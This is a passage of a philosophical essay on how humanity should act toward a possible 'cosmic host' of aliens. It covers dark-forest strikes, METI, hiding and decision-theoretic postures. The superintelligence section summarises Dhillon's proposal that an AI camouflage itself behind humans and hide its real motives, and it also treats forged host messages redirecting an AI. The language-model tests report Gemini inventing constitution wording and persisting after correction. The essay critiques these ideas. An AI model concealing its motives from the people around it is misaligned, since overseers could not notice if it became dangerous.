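### Reasons for the host to favour growth

Bostrom's guess about resources supports the opposite conclusion. *Base Camp* suggests that humans should contribute to a cosmic pool by securing resources and later placing them under cosmic norms. A civilization that stayed on one planet forever could break no rules and still contribute very little, because nobody would use the light of nearby stars for anything the host valued. If intelligent life is sparse, some regions may also be beyond the reach of every member of the host, and nobody else could make up for human inaction there.

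Some hosts with impartial values might go further and destroy humanity. Baum and colleagues point out that a universalist that valued lives might do this to support more lives with the same resources. They compare this to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. Such a host would have more reason to destroy humanity if humans left resources idle. But a host that would replace humans so readily does not wish them well, so it does not meet the definition of a benevolent host.

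Whether a benevolent host would want humans to expand depends largely on whether the host can reach this part of the galaxy. If it already can, it does not need humans to secure anything, and humans who seized resources for safekeeping would be taking what others had chosen to leave alone. The case for expansion is strongest when the host cannot get here and no other civilization is nearby. Humans do not know whether they are in that situation.

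A civilization can take time to find out what a benevolent host would want. Bostrom tentatively concludes that delays in harvesting resources are fairly unimportant to the host, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale. The Sun's lifetime is about ten billion years, so a century is a hundred-millionth of it. Delay also puts some distant galaxies permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but waiting a thousand years would lose only about one in five million of the galaxies that a civilization could otherwise reach.

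Travelling slowly is more of a problem than starting late. Speed matters little within the Milky Way, since crossing it at 1% of the speed of light takes about nine million years longer than crossing it at 10%, which is less than 0.1% of ten billion years. But a civilization that never exceeded 1% would reach only about a thousandth as many other galaxies as one travelling at 10%. A host that wanted humans to secure as much as possible would therefore mind a late start much less than a permanently slow pace, and it would mind most if humans never started.

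Bostrom also describes a middle course between grabbing resources and renouncing them. Humans could keep the option of using them open, and stay willing to use them for moral ends, until the host makes contact or humans come closer to its understanding. This works only if later generations are inclined to follow cosmic norms. Otherwise, the host might care a great deal about what people decide now.

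Keeping the option open would satisfy a patient benevolent host but might not satisfy a fearful one. As the discussion of submission showed, a fearful host has reason to demand a permanent limit on growth. If humans bound themselves never to leave the solar system, they could not later contribute resources from beyond it, even if they discovered that the host wanted them to.

### Whether hiding is an offence

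A civilization can hide by not broadcasting, by masking its traces, or by deceiving observers. A benevolent host might judge each of these very differently.

Not broadcasting is the easiest to defend. People don't generally owe strangers an introduction, and the willingness to listen and learn that Bostrom recommends requires only a receiver. There could be exceptions, such as a duty to warn another young civilization of danger, but humans know of nobody to warn. If the host expects newcomers to announce themselves, it has not told humans so, and it could hardly blame them for staying silent.

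Zookeepers would have even less cause to complain about our hiding, because they are hiding too. Baum and colleagues mention that zookeepers might have built a virtual planetarium around Earth to make the universe look empty. They may apply different rules to themselves than to us, but they evidently don't think that hiding is always wrong.

Some masking is good engineering, such as communicating with spacecraft by laser, which also saves power. When the only purpose is to hide, the host would probably want to know from whom and why. Camouflage against predators is much like locking a door, and a host that knew of predators should understand it. But masking a weapons programme so that the host could not object would be evasion.

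Humans could make themselves harder for distant hunters to find while still letting a benevolent observer nearby inspect whatever it liked. Activity that is too faint to detect from a hundred light-years away may be obvious to a probe in the solar system. If the benevolent observer were also far away, though, dimming human signals to avoid the hunters would make them fainter for the observer too.

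The laser cloak that Kipping and Teachey proposed would go beyond masking by giving astronomers in the target system a false measurement. Many people think it is acceptable to lie to a would-be murderer, but the cloak's operators would not know whether those astronomers were hostile.

Baum and colleagues sensibly distinguish withholding from lying. They would withhold details of human biology, which an enemy might use to design a weapon. They also advise leaving evidence of rapid growth and environmental damage out of messages, but not denying it, because aliens who had already seen the evidence could catch humans "in a lie". Their argument for honesty is prudential, but a benevolent host might also object to lies on moral grounds. They also say that humanity should avoid appearing to expand rapidly. Humans could do that by growing slowly or by hiding fast growth, but only slow growth would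 protect the neighbours whom a benevolent host cares about.

An example from Bostrom shows why hiding cannot replace compliance. A new immigrant may have moral reason to obey a country's laws, even laws that seem mildly harmful, that they had no part in making, and that they could break unnoticed. Similarly, if cosmic norms forbid threatening other civilizations, a hidden weapon still violates them.

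In *Base Camp*, Bostrom suggests that people who follow moral norms only because they fear punishment may be morally defective. He also says that civilizations can disapprove of a type of act without knowing of every instance. A host could therefore disapprove of secret aggression in general, and a civilization that cared about the host's opinion would have reason to avoid such aggression even if it were certain to go unnoticed.

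The immigrant example also shows that compliance does not require exposure, since an immigrant can obey the law without reporting every movement to the police. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an immigrant can look up the law, while humans can at best infer broad rules, such as not harming others without good cause. Humans already have reason to follow most of those rules. They have much less reason to obey a strange and burdensome rule that someone merely imagines the host might hold.

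### Where a benevolent host agrees with a hostile one

A benevolent host and a fearful one agree most clearly about weapons. Both would prefer that humans not build weapons that could reach other civilizations, and neither has much reason to object to shelters. Against a predator, however, weapons may be useful as a deterrent.

Silence helps against any hostile host that has not yet found Earth. A benevolent host would often have no preference about whether Earth sends signals, and the main exception is a zookeeper waiting for a message. Silence would probably only delay contact with the zookeeper, because it already knows where Earth is, but the delay could be serious if humans needed its help soon. Hiding is also compatible with deference only when it is limited to silence and honest forms of masking, since a benevolent host may object to deception.

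The hosts would disagree about human growth more over the long run than they do now. A fearful host wants humans to stay weak, and a benevolent host that protects its neighbours would want humans to expand slowly, if at all. A benevolent host with no access to this region might eventually want humans to expand a long way, but it would lose almost nothing if they waited. Rapid expansion in the near future is therefore hard to justify under any of these hosts. A promise never to expand, however, might please the fearful host and disappoint the distant benevolent one.

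Together, these choices mean not broadcasting, not expanding fast, and not building weapons that could reach others. A benevolent host could accept this restraint for a long time, and it would give a fearful host less reason to attack.

The two cases differ more in how humans should respond to demands, since only a benevolent host has any moral claim to obedience. This difference disappears if a host orders humans to attack a harmless neighbour, because the order would be strong evidence that the host was not benevolent.

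The hosts may differ most over superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host may want humans to build it, but a fearful host could see it as the sudden leap in power that the host most wants to prevent.

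## Building superintelligence under either host

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A benevolent host and a fearful one could disagree about whether and when humans should build it, and what it should be like.

### Why a host might want superintelligence

Bostrom begins with hosts that cannot reach this region directly. Humans are of little use to such a host because they have little motivation to follow cosmic norms, know little about what the norms require, and have almost no power beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could work out the norms more reliably, understand any reasons to comply, and have the technology to do so. A host that cares what happens here may therefore want humans to build one, if it expects the region to go better with superintelligence than without.

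Whether that proviso is met depends on what the AI is like. Bostrom thinks that, under a very wide range of values and circumstances, a host would welcome an AI aligned with the host itself. An AI that was only a decent cooperator could still be a useful trading partner, but a quarrelsome one might be worse than having no AI.

The host might want no superintelligence here at all. Bostrom treats this as a limiting case, in which an AI aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Its conclusion would be more reliable than any human guess, so creating it would carry little risk for the host. Bostrom accepts that never creating an AI may differ in value from creating one that later switches itself off.

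The limiting case protects the host only if the builders align the AI correctly. A slightly misaligned AI might find reasons to keep running. Even if the AI did shut down, humans would still know how to build another, perhaps one that isn't disposed to stop.

The argument is also weaker for hosts that already have access. A simulator, or a civilization with probes in the solar system, does not need an AI here to extend its reach.

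### Which delays a host would mind

Bostrom thinks a delay in building superintelligence matters little to the host in itself. He is more concerned that a delay could mean superintelligence never arrives, because humanity might first go extinct or stagnate permanently. He expects new technology to make both more likely. Better weapons could cause extinction, and AI that detects and suppresses dissent could make a repressive order permanent. Some delays could still help, since a race to build superintelligence might end in a war that a slower approach would avoid.

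Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead works out how to build superintelligence, then stops to double-check its safety. This pause is self-limiting because competitors will eventually catch up. In the second, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban everyone from running advanced AI models. This pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the agencies enforcing the ban may grow stronger while it lasts.

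Timing could also affect the AI's character, but Bostrom finds it very unclear how. Later development gives researchers longer to solve alignment, but earlier development might leave less spare computing power for a new AI to exploit, which could make its initial growth less explosive and easier to manage. It is also unclear whether an AI aligned with humans would suit the host better than an unaligned one.

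This uncertainty could easily decide whether the host prefers delay. Suppose the host benefits only if humans build a friendly superintelligence, and a century's delay adds one percentage point to the chance that they never build superintelligence at all. The century itself is only a hundred-millionth of the Sun's lifetime, so the added risk is a loss about a million times as large. But if the delay also raises the chance that the AI is friendly from 50% to 52%, the overall chance of success rises from 50% to about 51.5%, and the host should prefer to wait. Bostrom's conclusion that the host disfavours delays that risk permanent failure holds, as he says, only if other things are equal.

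There is also a case for speed that doesn't depend on a host. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive and sets aside aliens, simulations and other "arcane" matters. Suppose people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

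(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. When waiting makes the AI safer, the best delay in the model is usually no more than a few years. For many assumptions, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, much like the leading developer's voluntary pause. Someone who rejects the cosmic host can therefore still favour speed. But the calculation leaves out future generations, whom a host might care about far more than the people now alive.

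### The jump as a reason to strike

For a fearful host, the danger is that a weak civilization could become a deadly one before anybody can check on it again. In Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, the chance π that another civilization is a threat combines p, the chance that it is hostile now, with γ, the chance that a civilization not now hostile becomes a lethal threat before the next check:

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ)

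In the earlier example where strikes succeed 90% of the time, striking was safer once the threat exceeded about 10%. If p is 5%, a γ of just over 5% is enough to raise the threat above that level.

Ou acknowledges that this treats a civilization able to destroy another as willing to do so. In the model, γ is also small when growth is predictable. If random variation averages out to zero, γ is at most σ²/c², where σ is the standard deviation of the civilization's future strength and c is the gap between its expected strength and the lethal level, both on a logarithmic scale. If the lethal level is a thousand times the expected strength, c is 6.9. With a σ of 0.5, strength typically ends up within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast, and γ is at most 0.5%. With a σ of 2, the typical factor is about 7 and the limit rises to 8%, which is enough to allow a strike in the example. However, steady growth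 does not reassure a host that expects it to reach the lethal level anyway.

If the host were 100 light-years away, the AI would have at least 200 years to spread or build defences before a weapon launched in response to the jump to superintelligence could arrive. A distant fearful host therefore has reason to act on a forecast, before anyone has built superintelligence. Refusing to build it would protect humans from such a host only if the host could tell that they would keep refusing. The jump itself is more likely to trigger an attack by a host with a probe in the solar system, which could attack before the AI had spread.

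A pause would matter even less to the near-light-speed travellers described in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*. If their clocks ran 10,000 times slower than ours, a fifty-year delay would last less than two days for them.

The host must also consider civilizations it has not noticed, which might punish an attack or help those that refrain. Dam gives an example in which the neighbour is certain to attack in every later round and nearly every attack succeeds. Striking is then the better choice, whatever else the attacker believes, only if the attacker thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that an unseen party will act over two later rounds. The limit falls to 39.8% over six rounds and 3.9% over two hundred. Above the limit, whether to strike depends on what the unseen parties would do. A host that only suspected Earth would attack would have less to gain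 from striking, so its limit would be lower. A leap in capability is therefore a motive for attack, but it does not make attacking rational for every fearful host.

A predatory host would give humans a reason to build superintelligence quickly, since it could make Earth harder to destroy and better able to retaliate. Hostile and benevolent hosts therefore call for conflicting conduct mainly when the hostile host acts out of fear.

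Hiding and deferring conflict most over whether to build superintelligence at all. If humans never built it, a benevolent host that cannot reach this region could lose nearly everything it hoped for here, while a fearful host nearby might prefer that outcome. Both hosts could exist at once, because the benevolent one need not be able to reach Earth. Detecting an alien civilization would not settle the question. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds it unclear whether evidence of advanced aliens should make humans speed up or slow down work on superintelligence.

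The two hosts differ less over when to build superintelligence. A short, self-limiting pause would hardly affect the distant host, and it would suit a fearful one if researchers used the time to make the AI's growth more gradual. But if computing power accumulated during the pause, the eventual jump in capability could be larger. A fearful host therefore would not always prefer a delay, unless the delay were permanent.

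### An AI that both hosts might accept

Once humans have decided to build superintelligence, there is more room for agreement about its character. Bostrom thinks the direction of a new AI's goals probably matters less to the host than how cooperative the AI is. Its cooperativeness depends partly on how it makes decisions and partly on whether modest resources would satisfy it. He suggests that giving an AI easily satisfied goals might be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes.

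An AI like this would leave room for others, which would please a benevolent host, and it would have less reason to take what belongs to a fearful one. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that seek unlimited resources, a host would have reason to want humans to solve alignment before building superintelligence. But Bostrom notes that if most of the host's members are products of failed alignment, and such failures all lead to the same goal, they might welcome another AI that shared it.

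An AI with modest goals would not necessarily act modestly. Even if it wanted only one star system, it could keep building defences to raise its chance of holding that system from 99% to 99.9%, and a neighbour might mistake the defences for preparations to attack. To act modestly, the AI would also have to tolerate some risk of losing the system. A fearful host could not observe the AI's goals from a distance, so it would have to judge the AI by how fast it grew and what it built.

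In *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, Dhillon (2025) argues that the AI should hide behind humanity. Dhillon reasons that biological life looks slow to spread and is therefore less alarming than a machine intelligence that visibly breaks away from its makers. The AI should keep its energy use within a plausible human range, expand only through human projects, and pass off its large computations as ordinary research. It should not announce its good intentions, because observers could take that for a trick. Dhillon adds that this strategy would give the AI a reason to keep humans alive, since it would lose its camouflage without them.

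Slow growth might help, but the disguise would achieve little. An observer light-years away might detect heat or radio waves but could hardly tell whether a person or an AI had ordered the work. An observer close enough to tell could probably see through the disguise. The AI might also imitate human activity after humans had gone. Dhillon admits that the plan treats human flourishing as a means to the AI's survival and hides the AI's real motives from the people around it. A benevolent host would have reason to object to that deception, which would also make it harder for humans to notice if the AI became dangerous.

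A cooperative AI might instead want to announce itself, perhaps to find trading partners. That would carry the same risk as any other broadcast. An AI that listened before broadcasting would lose some chances to trade but would be better suited to either host.

### Impostors

An AI that obeyed messages from a host would also obey anyone who could forge them. The forger might be a criminal, a government, another AI or a hostile civilization. Suppose the chance of a genuine message in a given year is one in a million, and the chance of a convincing forgery is one in a hundred. Only about one in 10,000 convincing messages would then be genuine.

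A sender could prove its power, for example by solving a problem far beyond human ability or, if it was a simulator, by changing something that seemed fixed by physics. But that would not show that the sender was benevolent or had any right to command, because a predator or a rival AI could also be powerful.

The AI in Bostrom's limiting case would be especially vulnerable if it trusted such messages, because a forger would only need to convince it that the host wanted it gone. If the AI was protecting humans from other dangers, a successful lie could end that protection.

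Bostrom's proposal does not require this kind of obedience. He wants an AI that respects cosmic norms, which it would have to infer without any message. *What can we say about the cosmic host* defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect one another to follow. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination. On this definition, an order from a single powerful sender does not establish a norm, even if the sender is who it claims to be.

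Deference to general norms is harder to exploit. To redirect the AI, an impostor would have to change the AI's whole view of what many different civilizations would accept, and a single message should rarely do that. The AI could still learn from messages by testing their claims, and try harmless suggestions in small, reversible steps.

However, the AI might infer the wrong norms, or persuade itself that cosmic norms matched what it already wanted. The LessWrong essay expresses doubt that a superintelligence could establish even that the host exists by reasoning and simulation alone, because that might require evidence from searching for or contacting aliens. It suggests giving cosmic norms a small weight at first and more as the evidence improves. That would limit the harm from early mistakes, though an impostor could still try to supply the evidence.

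Both kinds of host have reason to prefer an AI that resists impostors. A benevolent host would not want a predator to take over the AI. A fearful host might like an AI that obeyed the host's orders, but if the AI obeyed anyone who sounded convincing, someone else could use it as a weapon.

### Tests on language models

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would treat a cosmic host, but the project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested how existing language models respond to the idea. Its March 2026 results cover 30 moral dilemmas that language models wrote using themes from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. The tested models had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following presumed cosmic norms.

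Each model answered first without special instructions and then with a written constitution in its prompt. To produce the constitutions, a language model played six delegates with different ethical outlooks, one of them representing the cosmic host. The delegates amended a set of principles based on an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude, and a model combined their amendments. One version assumed a 10% chance that the host and its norms exist, and another assumed 90%.

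| Model | First choices without a constitution | Change in cosmic first choices with the 90% version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Less fixed than the others; cosmic norms 18% of the time | Up 17 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Mostly human welfare | Up 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Human welfare 53%, suffering 40%, cosmic norms 7% | Up 3 points |
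| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | Mostly reducing suffering | Down |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Mostly reducing suffering | Little change |

Most tests had three runs, and a few had only one. If a model changes its answer to one of the 30 dilemmas in every run, its result moves by 3.3 points. Both Claude models shifted by about that much, and Gemini shifted by about five times as much. Even with the 90% constitution, Gemini ranked the cosmic answer last 53% of the time.

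Another constitution omitted all mention of aliens and simulations, as well as the protections for human welfare, but kept general advice about choosing policies that similar agents could all follow. It raised Gemini's cosmic first choices by 25 points, so Gemini may have been responding more to reasoning about cooperation than to the idea of a host. But this constitution also omitted a rule that put preventing severe suffering first, which could explain part of the difference.

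The project also recorded long conversations between models, which tended to settle on restraint, with no broadcasting, no aggressive expansion, and internal development before reaching outward. Gemini's output in one conversation included a warning that an AI trained to expect a peaceful galaxy could end up in a dark forest and reveal its position by proposing trade. Another suggestion was to release an archive of human history into space that would not transmit but that an advanced civilization could decode.

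The agreement was incomplete. Two copies of Gemini that had read a summary of Bostrom's paper settled on a compromise they called the "Submarine". Two copies that had read the whole paper split between a visible "Lighthouse" and a hidden "Moss". The impostor problem also came up in the conversations, under the name "False God Exploit".

One failure suggests that deference could go wrong even without an impostor. In two group discussions, Gemini had the 10% constitution but insisted that the document expressed about 90% confidence in the host, and made up wording to match. The other models quoted the real text to it, but in one discussion it never corrected itself. The researcher could not reproduce the error later that month.

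These tests are some evidence that training gives models different dispositions toward a supposed host, and that a prompt can change some models much more than others. The tests are weak evidence about hosts, because none of the models had observed one. The models learned from overlapping human writing, including science fiction and arguments about the dark forest, so their agreement on restraint does not independently confirm that restraint is wise. Answers to invented dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what an AI would do with real power. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro that same month. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved only 12 points with the 90% constitution, and all three companies have since released newer models.

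## Comparing postures across the hypotheses

Humans have to choose a posture without knowing which host exists, so their posture will be the same whichever one does. Decision theorists have several rules for making such choices, and the rules can lead to different postures.

### Four rules and one table

- One posture dominates another if it does at least as well under every host and better under at least one.
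- A posture's expected value is the average of its scores, giving each host a weight equal to its probability.
- Maximin means choosing the posture whose worst score is highest.
- Minimax regret means choosing the posture whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a posture's score under some host and the best score that any posture gets under that host.

The table applies these rules to four postures, using invented scores from 0 to 100. The scores reflect the earlier conclusions that silence helps against hosts that have not found Earth, that weapons deter predators but alarm fearful hosts, and that benevolent hosts may differ over growth.

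| Posture | Fearful hostile | Predatory hostile | Benevolent, favours restraint | Benevolent, favours growth | Worst score | Average | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet and armed | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Quiet restraint | 60 | 45 | 90 | 60 | 45 | 63.75 | 40 |
| Open and submissive | 50 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 57.5 | 30 |
| Open and expanding | 10 | 15 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 38.75 | 60 |

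A civilization practicing quiet restraint does not broadcast, expand fast, or build weapons that could reach others. An open and submissive civilization announces itself, disarms, and does what the host asks, including expanding if the host wants that.

No posture dominates another. Quiet restraint comes closest, since it beats quiet arming under every host except a predator, and open submission under every host except one that favours growth. Its lowest score is 45, higher than any other posture's lowest, and it has the highest average, 63.75, if all four hosts are equally likely.

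Open submission does best on minimax regret. It is not the best choice under any single host, but its largest regret is only 30 points, under a predator. Quiet restraint has a regret of 40 under the growth-favouring host, where it scores 60 and open expansion scores 100.

Whether a posture is robust, meaning acceptable under every hypothesis taken seriously, therefore depends on what counts as acceptable. Only quiet restraint scores at least 45 whatever the host, and only open submission always comes within 30 points of the best available score.

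The probabilities matter too. Suppose the growth-favouring host has probability g and the other three are equally likely. The expected values are then:

- 65 − 5g for quiet restraint
- 50 + 30g for open submission
- about 18.3 + 81.7g for open expansion
- 50 for quiet arming

Quiet restraint is best until g reaches about 0.43, open submission is best from there to about 0.61, and open expansion is best above that. If the predator's probability varies instead and the other three hosts stay equally likely, arming is best only when the predator is more than 80% likely.

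Equal odds are a starting point with no evidence behind them. Baum and colleagues sorted many contact scenarios into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones, but declined to estimate any probabilities and warned that their long list of harmful scenarios did not make harm likely. For the same reason, splitting benevolence into two columns should not make it twice as probable. But quiet restraint still has the highest average if the two benevolent hosts share a third of the probability and each hostile one gets a third, or if the two hostile hosts share a third and each benevolent one gets a third.

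### The scores that decide the result

When the hypotheses are equally likely, quiet restraint leads open submission only because it does better under a predator. It wins by 10 points under the fearful host and 10 under the restraint-favouring host but loses by 20 under the growth-favouring host, so these differences cancel. Its 25-point advantage under a predator depends on concealment working. If predators have already found Earth, or do not exist, the two postures tie when the three hosts are equally likely.

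The maximin result is more fragile. Quiet restraint beats quiet arming by only 5 points, 45 to 40. If Earth could arm in a way that alarmed a fearful host slightly less, raising its score to 46, arming would win. Maximin also doesn't weight the worst case by its probability, so a host with a one in a billion chance of existing could determine the choice.

An odder weakness of minimax regret is that removing an option humans would not choose anyway can reverse the choice between two others. If humans ruled out open expansion and deleted its row, the best score under the growth-favouring host would fall from 100 to 80. Quiet restraint's largest regret would then fall from 40 to 20, and it would beat open submission. Open submission's win on regret is therefore weaker evidence in its favour than it first appears.

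The most important number may be the 60 for quiet restraint under the growth-favouring host. That score is based on the assumption that restraint could easily become permanent. But that host would hardly mind a delay of a few centuries, so restraint that later generations could end should score higher. At 80 or above, quiet restraint dominates open submission. At 90, it is best until the growth-favouring host is about 82% likely. Reversibility helps quiet restraint more than any plausible improvement in concealment would, because silence preserves the choice of whether to make an irreversible broadcast.

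If open expansion scored more than 200 under the growth-favouring host, its average score at equal odds would instead be higher than that of quiet restraint. Someone who thinks the host's approval is worth billions of times more than human survival could use expected value to justify almost anything. The scale of 0 to 100 rules out such valuations by assumption.

### If nobody is there

There may be no host whose treatment of Earth depends on what humans do. In that case, whatever humans gave up by showing restraint would bring them no protection.

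If there is nobody else out there, most restraint gives up little. Unsent messages would have had no recipients, and interstellar weapons would have had no foreign target. Ordinary radio and asteroid radar can continue. The loss could come from slower growth.

If the four hosts are equally likely, quiet restraint scores an average of 25 points more than open expansion. If there is a 90% chance that no host matters, the expected gain from restraint falls to 2.5 points. Restraint is then worthwhile if it scores less than about 2.8 points below expansion in an empty universe, because 0.9 × 2.8 is about 2.5. If the chance is 99%, that limit falls to about a quarter of a point.

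Suppose that spreading through an empty universe is worth 100 points and never spreading is worth 0. Starting a century late loses only about a millionth of a point, but each percentage point added to the chance that humans never spread loses a whole point. At 99%, then, a quarter of a point could justify centuries of delay, but not a policy that raised the chance of permanent confinement by even half a percentage point.

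Delay is also dangerous, because one disaster can destroy a civilization that lives in one place. If living only on Earth added 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk each century, the added risk would reach the quarter-point limit in about 250 years. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would reduce that risk, and quiet restraint allows them. This calculation leaves out the benefits of faster growth that people alive today might lose.

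Restraint could be wise even if there is no host and the galaxy is empty. Korhonen points out that the logic of interstellar deterrence applies between a home world and its own colonies as much as between species. Independent human settlements with fast ships could come to fear each other, and light-speed delay would make their disputes hard to settle. Expanding slowly, with agreements in place first, could reduce that risk.

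### Three policies on messages

Real proposals are narrower than these postures, and nearly all concern signals. For example, Haqq-Misra's three stances on METI differ in whether M, the expected value of a response, is assumed to be negative, positive or zero.

Supporters of precautionary malevolence usually call for a worldwide moratorium on transmitting. Haqq-Misra objects that a moratorium meant to last until people know more would really last until somebody detected aliens. That may be so, but humans could still use the time to build shelters and agree on who may speak for them. Some supporters would wait until humans are morally more mature, which Haqq-Misra takes to mean at least hundreds of years. He asks why they would search for signals they do not intend to answer. One reason is that listening can warn of danger without revealing the listener.

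Even if we assume aliens are benevolent, a message is worth sending only if pM exceeds the cost C, which Haqq-Misra expects to fall as space telescopes identify better targets. Many supporters of messaging argue that advanced aliens must have noticed Earth already, so any harm they could do should have happened by now.

Under preliminary neutrality, no public body has a reason to pay for messages, though private senders may still send them. Haqq-Misra supports this stance by pointing out that no reply has come to the few messages that could have received one by now. But this silence is evidence that p is small, and it is little evidence about M, the value of a response if one comes.

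Preliminary neutrality also leaves the decision to whoever is most optimistic, because even a careful majority can't prevent a broadcast just by refraining from sending one. The sender bears C, while everyone on Earth shares M. Suppose that broadcasting is a bad idea and that ten groups are each able to do it. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one transmits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

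Quiet restraint falls between these stances. It rules out deliberate messages, as precautionary malevolence does, but it leaves Earth about as detectable as it is now, as preliminary neutrality does. Haqq-Misra notes that an extreme precautionary policy would also require suppressing city lights and the chemical signs of industry in the atmosphere, which would be far more burdensome.

*The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* distinguishes weak messages from strong ones. If humans are going to keep using radio anyway, messages that are harder to detect than ordinary leakage add little risk, and they could involve the public and give scientists practice. Whether to send strong messages depends on whether the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. The distinction is sensible, but the benefits of weak messages come mostly from composing them, which people can do without sending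 anything.

### Vakoch's case for transmitting

Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, which is devoted to sending such messages, defended them in a podcast debate with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*. He mainly argues that hiding is no longer possible, because any civilization a couple of centuries ahead of ours can already detect our leakage. In his view, the only thing such a civilization does not know is that we want to talk, and it may be waiting for us to show that we are serious.

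Distance limits this argument. Vakoch estimates that within a couple of hundred years humans will be able to detect leakage like ours from 500 light-years away. But our radio signals have been travelling for only about a century, so they can't have reached anyone that far away. When Mounk raised the case of a civilization a thousand light-years away, Vakoch agreed that a powerful message could reveal Earth to it for the first time, but said such a distant star would be a poor target because an answer would take two thousand years. A beam aimed at a closer star would still continue past it, spreading and weakening, and might cross other systems beyond it.

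The claim that any harm should already have happened is weaker still. Mounk suggests that destroying every planet with life might take too many resources, so hunters might wait until a civilization develops radio. They could then have already launched an attack in response to our first signals, or still be deciding whether to.

Vakoch also thinks people overestimate the danger for psychological reasons. They tend to see acting as riskier than not acting, they remember vivid stories of invasion, and they dislike losses more than they value equal gains. Mounk answers that this criticism does not apply when the loss could be total. Someone lost in a forest who has enough food is not irrational to leave an unknown berry alone, though a starving person should probably eat it.

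The case for contact depends partly on how much danger humanity is already in. Vakoch surveyed people in several countries about what they would say to another civilization, and one of the strongest themes was "Please help." He argues that the alternative to METI is not a safe, stable future, since humans may be destroying the conditions they depend on. This is the best part of his case, because being detected could be safer than hiding if contact removed enough of humanity's existing dangers. In the invented table, if help were worth another 13 points under each benevolent host, open submission would have the higher average at equal odds. However, the survey responses are not evidence that anyone would provide that help.

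Vakoch's own forecast is a reason to wait. He says searches have covered a few tens of thousands of stars and expects them to cover a million within a decade. If senders waited that long, they would know much more about whether anyone nearby is already transmitting, and the ten-year delay would be short compared with the decades or centuries each exchange of messages would take.

Korhonen gives METI some support with a different argument. A paranoid civilization would have to treat a message as possible bait, since an apparently easy target could be a trap. Korhonen therefore rates messaging as fairly low-risk, although a possible trap would deter only a hunter that feared somebody stronger. Korhonen is more worried about interstellar probes, which agrees with the low scores for open expansion under both hostile hosts.

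### Who decides

According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), Vakoch proposed in a letter to *Nature Physics* that scientists judge METI projects by ordinary peer review. Publicly funded observatories would weigh requests to transmit against all other requests for their equipment. Reviewers could judge whether a project would use a transmitter well, but they have no special standing to accept a risk for everyone else, and a private group with its own transmitter would not need their approval. The article objects that individuals are already making such decisions without agreement among researchers or time for public reflection.

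The main change in international rules came on 1 June 2026, when the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a version from 2010. The Academy asks people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence to join international consultations, through the United Nations and similar bodies, on whether to answer a confirmed detection and what to say. It says "no reply should be sent" until those consultations finish.

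The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) presented this in a press release as a consensus dating back to its first declaration in 1989, but the wording on replies changed between drafts. As Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, an October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, an August 2025 draft offered a milder alternative, and the September 2025 draft required researchers to send no reply while consultations continued. The press release also describes a process involving more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Roughly that many people received an invitation to comment on the August draft, and Garrett and colleagues report 30 responses on its content.

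The new rule leaves three gaps:

- It does not cover METI. In a footnote, the International Academy of Astronautics sets aside messages sent before any confirmed detection as a separate subject. Humans therefore have a rule for the situation in which they would know something about the recipient, and none for the situation in which they know nothing.
- Nobody has yet written the procedures for consultation, which the Academy left to a separate agreement. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, still listed the question of a reply in October among the subjects that need further guidance.
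- Nobody can enforce it. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes all such proposals as voluntary, and sees in this an argument for much stronger global institutions, while accepting that governments will not build them just in case somebody finds aliens.

The lack of enforcement matters more now that scientists are not the only people who could pursue a signal. Garrett points out that large companies have the computing power and AI, and in some cases the receivers, to study one on their own, with no duty to publish their findings. Openness creates a different problem, because astronomers can confirm a detection only by telling other observatories where to look, and anyone with that information would know where to aim a transmitter.

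As policy, the declaration resembles quiet restraint. It calls for a pause that humans can end, and it takes no position on whether the aliens are friendly. Haqq-Misra's preliminary neutrality would also suspend all METI after a detection so that the world could discuss it. That stance differs from a moratorium in what people may do before a detection, which the Academy left open.

### Agents that nobody has listed

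The payoff table has four hosts and assumes that only one of them exists. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* examines how that assumption could be wrong. In the paper, an agent has located a neighbour and must strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as long as possible, which Dam measures as the expected number of time steps it is alive to begin. A step is the time a nearby agent needs to reply, so for civilizations it could last decades or centuries.

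Facts about the neighbour settle the question only if the deciding agent and the neighbour are alone. An unseen third agent might attack or help the deciding agent, or attack the neighbour, possibly because of what the deciding agent chose to do. Dam examines how likely such interference can be before the two-agent answer becomes unreliable.

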